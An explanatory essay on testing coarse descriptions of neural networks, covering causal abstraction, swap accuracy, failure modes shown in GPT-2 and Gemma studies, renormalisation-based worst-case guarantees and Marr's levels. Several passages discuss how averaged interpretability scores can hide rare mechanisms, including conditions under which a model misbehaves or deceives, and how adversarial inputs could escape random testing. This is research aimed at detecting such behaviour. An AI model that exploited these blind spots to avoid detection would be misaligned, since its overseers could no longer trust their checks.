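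A 2017 neuroscience exercise by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording shows how hard it can be to find the right concepts even with complete data. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early video games, and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of three games. Those transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to need, so a label like "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

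This chip has a good coarse description, its list of instructions, which programmers use without thinking about transistors. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes the chip in a benchmark of systems whose correct coarse descriptions are known. The paper's best measures accept descriptions of the chip in terms of logic gates and instructions, and reject versions with deliberate errors. Jonas and Kording's methods had no way to find such a description, but a test like this can at least recognise one.

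### Swapping an intermediate result

A description can predict the right outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers match each variable in the coarse model to a separate group of parts in the network, and choose a map $\tau$ that translates the state of the parts into values of the variables. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the network if

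$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the coarse model. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention, $\omega(i)$ is the counterpart, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the coarse model after it. Researchers should get the same result whether they change the network and then translate, or translate the change and make it in the coarse model.

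*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The coarse model first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$. Suppose researchers think a group of neurons, $L$, holds $S$. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of $L$. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activations. In the coarse model, the same swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

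| What $L$ really holds | Network's answer after the swap | Share of all swaps that match the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 10% |
| $x + y + z$ | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 10% |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6.7% |

All four networks add correctly, so their ordinary answers can't be used to tell them apart. The last column gives the share of all input pairs for which the network matches the coarse model after a swap. Researchers call this interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. If $L$ holds only $x$, for example, the network matches the coarse model only when both inputs have the same $y$, which happens in a tenth of pairs.

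The coarse model treats 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 as the same state, because both give $S = 6$. If the network stored which pair it was given and used that later, some swaps would fail. The test therefore checks whether the discarded details affect later behavior. In Herbert Simon's example of a near-decomposable building, a description using only each room's average temperature would pass after a few hours, since by then only those averages affect the other rooms.

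If those details make no difference, the coarse description may be a better explanation as well as a shorter one. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, attributing the network's answer to the exact activations for 2 + 4 would wrongly suggest that 1 + 5 would have led to a different answer.

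Circuits have to pass this kind of test too, because a circuit leaves out most of the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats circuits, pruned networks and hand-written models as simplified models that should respond to internal changes as the original does. Researchers who choose small parts therefore still have to justify what they leave out.

### When the two models agree only sometimes

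Coarse models rarely match trained networks perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the study of large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions, which raises the question of how to interpret a partial match, such as a score of 70%.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly and tested several coarse models at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, the coarse model that adds the first two numbers before the third matched the network better than those that start with another pair, though not fully. The network seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

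Only one coarse model scored 100% at every layer. Its single intermediate variable is the total of all three numbers, so it doesn't show how the network adds them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a description's strength, the share of inputs for which it specifies anything about the intermediate steps. In a second task, with 64 possible logical expressions, a single description could account perfectly for at most half the inputs. Using different descriptions for different inputs raised this share to 75% in one case and 88% in another.

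An average score can also hide a consistent failure. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small on a task whose answer is "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if C holds. One location in the network appeared to store the answer, with a swap accuracy of 78%. They sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always worked, and found that the location tracked only C. In three-quarters of the inputs, A and B don't both hold, so C alone determines the answer.

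A short calculation shows how misleading this could become. Let $p$ be the share of inputs in which A and B both hold, and suppose C holds half the time. A location that stores only C will fail a swap if C is false in the input that supplies the activations and A and B both hold in exactly one of the two inputs. The swap accuracy is then

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2p(1-p) = 1 - p(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.25$ this gives 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. For $p = 0.001$ it gives 99.9%, so researchers could reasonably report that they had found where the network stores its answer, even though they had missed the whole mechanism involving A and B. If A and B were the conditions under which a model misbehaves, that mechanism would be the part that mattered most. Dan Hendrycks expects short explanations to fail on rare cases, as this one does.

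More testing helps, but rarer errors take more tests to find. Méloux and colleagues found that if a wrong description fails on a share $p$ of tests, the number of tests needed to catch it is proportional to $1/p$ and doesn't depend on the size of the network. Seeing at least one failure with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ random tests, or three million for a one-in-a-million error. Random tests may never find a failure that occurs only on prompts an attacker has designed.

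Li and colleagues partly remedy this by learning where a description applies. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. In their coarse model, Gemma finds the right statement by its position in the list. Gemma answered over 98% of questions correctly, but only 24% of pairs of questions passed swaps in both directions. The description worked for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in the middle. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features then picked out new questions on which swap accuracy was 98%.

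Coarse descriptions need a warning system like this. But the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Even a swap accuracy of 100% doesn't prove that a description is right. The score depends only on the final output, so errors in intermediate variables can go unnoticed, and the test never changes the parts that the description ignores. Méloux and colleagues built six pairs of valid and invalid descriptions to expose these faults. Swap accuracy detected only two of the six invalid descriptions. Their own measure detected all six, because it changes several variables at once, checks intermediate values and adds noise to the ignored parts, which should have no effect if those parts don't matter.

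Swaps also insert only activations that the network produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks than allowing arbitrary values. The restriction keeps the test realistic, but it leaves the description untested on any state that the chosen inputs don't produce.

A more basic problem is that the map $\tau$ can be too powerful. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. If each input leaves a distinct pattern in the activations, a powerful enough map can recover the input from that pattern and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Researchers then credit the network with a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues reached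 100% swap accuracy on the task with John and Mary in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations of the activations. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a correspondingly simple way, and some concepts don't appear to be stored so simply. The complexity of a coarse description therefore has to include the complexity of its map. A description with three variables and an enormous map may be as hard to understand as the network itself. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity may indicate how much of an algorithm a network has learned.

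### Testing an expert as one unit

The same test could help determine whether an expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a useful unit. Suppose researchers label an expert "closes brackets in LaTeX". Their coarse model gives it one variable with two values, "bracket due" and "no bracket due". They choose two tokens that the router sent to this expert, copy the expert's output from one to the other, and run the rest of the network.

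If a bracket is due at only one of the two tokens, swapping the expert's outputs should change the probability of a closing bracket in the direction the label implies. If a bracket is due at both tokens or at neither, the swap should not change the model's predictions. This second condition is harder to meet. If the expert also adds information about the text's subject, swapping its outputs between a physics paper and a mathematics paper would change the model's predictions even when a bracket is due in both.

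The score depends on which tokens are chosen. If a bracket is due at 5% of the expert's tokens, about 90% of random pairs contain no token where one is due. If the expert contributes little at such tokens, the coarse model would match it in nearly all of those pairs, but so would a label saying that the expert never does anything. Researchers should therefore report the score separately for each combination of values.

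Researchers who label a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model would also have to decide what belongs to the unit, since the label leaves out the router and the other experts that run on the same token. Adding noise to the other experts' outputs would show whether the function attributed to one expert depends on several.

If the expert fails the test, researchers can try the same swaps with a group of experts, or with some of the neurons inside one. Causal abstraction applies equally to units of any size, so researchers could use it to compare these candidates by a common standard, which the conflicting studies of OLMoE lacked.

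### Bounding the effect of what is left out

Swap tests estimate how well a coarse description works on the cases researchers try. A guarantee would have to limit the error that the missing detail could cause in every case. Physicists can sometimes provide such a limit through renormalisation, which tracks how a system's interactions change as the scale increases.

In the simplest model of a long row of tiny magnets, each magnet points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. The correlation between neighbours, $c$, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. Magnets $n$ places apart have a correlation of $c^n$. If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form a similar row, but with a correlation of $c^2$ between neighbours. Each repetition squares the correlation again, so a starting value of 0.8 falls to 0.64, 0.41, 0.17, 0.03 and then 0.0008.

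After five steps, neighbours in the new row were originally 32 places apart. Reversing one changes the average direction of the next by only about 0.0016, on a scale from −1 to 1. We have ignored 31 of every 32 magnets and still know how little each remaining magnet affects the next. Physicists call an influence irrelevant if it shrinks like this as the scale increases, and relevant if it grows. A weak magnetic field that pushes every magnet in the same direction is relevant, so a coarse description must include it.

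In February 2026, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues proposed adapting these ideas to neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want to choose a behaviour and an acceptable error, divide a network's features into relevant and irrelevant, and show that no disturbance confined to the irrelevant features could change the behaviour by more than that error. They call this property separation of scales. With it, the choice of a smallest unit would matter less, because researchers could stop at any scale where the remaining detail had a small enough effect.

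But networks have no obvious equivalent of distance. Each magnet directly affects only its neighbours, so its influence fades along the row, whereas one attention head in a network can carry information across thousands of tokens. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several possible measures of scale, and expect the right one, if there is one, to combine several of them. In text, a topic can stay the same for pages while grammar changes from word to word. In image generators that start from random noise, broad shapes appear before fine textures. Feature splitting in larger sparse autoencoder dictionaries also resembles an increase in resolution.

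So far this is mostly a plan. The best-developed theory concerns idealised networks, especially infinitely wide ones, where theorists can rank patterns by how quickly the network learns them and ignore the slowest. Greenspan and colleagues also point to newer work on less idealised networks, a proposed scale based on how text divides into tokens, and software that generates data with a known hierarchy. They still want to build a toy model of renormalisation in networks and a general tool for real ones. None of the results they describe sets an upper limit on how much discarded detail can affect a trained language model.

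They acknowledge that the plan could fail. Physicists know of "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink as the scale increases but still change the system's large-scale behaviour. There is reason to expect something similar in networks, because Bushnaq and colleagues could change a model's output by combining supposedly unimportant components. The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues consider reasonably achievable is also probabilistic, so it might cover accidents well but would protect less against someone who deliberately looks for improbable inputs.

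### Several levels at once

Philosophers who study interpretability have taken up Anderson's point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism". Researchers know every weight and operation exactly, but don't understand the system. Like Anderson, they accept that the low-level facts determine everything the network does, but deny that having those facts amounts to understanding.

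They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which to explain any machine that processes information, and thought that a full understanding requires all of them. The adding network illustrates the difference:

- **Computational:** what the system does and why. The network adds three numbers.
- **Algorithmic:** the steps it takes and how it represents the quantities. It might add the first two numbers and then the third.
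- **Implementation:** how the physical system carries out those steps. The weights specify a series of multiplications and additions, which a chip performs.

For this network, researchers know the first and last levels and have to discover the middle one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place mechanistic interpretability mainly at that middle level. They consider an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's, layer by layer, so two algorithms that give identical answers are not equally good explanations. They also argue that an explanation should compress what it explains, but not all compression helps, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

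Marr's levels correspond to different questions about a system, whereas features and experts differ in size. "This expert closes brackets" and "this neuron detects quotation marks" are both attempts to link an algorithm to a piece of the implementation. Researchers can therefore use large units to explain one step of an algorithm and small ones to explain another without contradiction. Both kinds of explanation will work only if people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this as a conjecture, and think interpretability would be intractable if it were false.

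### What each scale offers

| | Small parts | Modules such as experts | The whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average behaviour** | Hard to calculate, even for a network with 432 parameters | Can show which experts a subject needs | Scaling laws forecast average error well |
| **Rare failures** | Can reveal particular failures, but not show that none remain | Misses whatever the labels leave out | Averages hide them, though some directions help to detect them |
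| **Guarantees** | Proofs for very small networks | Only statistical evidence from tests | Exact results for idealised networks |
| **Human effort** | Very high, and grows with the number of parts | Lower if short labels are accurate | Lowest |

Whether a coarse description is good enough depends on what someone wants to predict. A developer choosing the size of the next model can rely on a scaling law, and an engineer who wants to run only the physics experts can measure how well those experts perform. In both cases, ordinary tests would reveal a mistake.

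Someone who wants to rule out deception can't rely on ordinary tests in this way. A coarse description would be enough only if they could show that the omitted details never change whether the model deceives, and nobody has that kind of bound for a large model.

Researchers can still save effort by adding detail only where a coarse description fails. In their logic task, Li and colleagues began with a model with only one variable, the final answer. The pattern of failed swaps led them to separate C from the combination of A and B, and a second round separated A from B. They recovered the whole algorithm and could distinguish it from another formula that gives the same answer for every input. However, they had chosen a task with a known answer and tested mostly one variable at a time. For a behaviour such as deception, researchers would first need to find inputs on which the coarse description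 visibly fails.
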